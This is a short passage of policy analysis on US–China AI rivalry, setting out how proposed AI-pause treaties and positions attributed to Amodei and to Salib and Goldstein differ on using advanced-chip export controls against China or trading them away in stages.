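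American officials also want to keep their lead over China. Trump played down calls for a slowdown in September, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chhabra told the senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. A cap already stops American companies from extending their lead by training better models. If Washington also dropped chip controls, China could buy chips to move closer to a fleet equal to America's, and the two countries would compete mainly on adoption, where American officials can do much less to help.

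The treaty proposals and Amodei differ on whom the chip controls should target. The MIRI draft aims them mainly at countries that stay outside the agreement, and Aguirre would do the same, so under either proposal China would get easier access to chips by signing. Amodei would keep the controls on China while coordinating with it. By December he was willing to support a pause if it included a verifiable global freeze that covered China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). That freeze would apply to development, so it would not by itself resolve the dispute over chips.

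Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, take a position between the two. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to obtain one that binds both sides. On that view, the controls are most useful as something to trade away. Washington could release chips in stages as inspections succeeded, starting with inference-only chips whose licences it could let lapse. Washington would have to trust that the restrictions on the chips could not be removed, and Beijing would have to let its firms depend on chips that stop working if Washington does not renew their licences.
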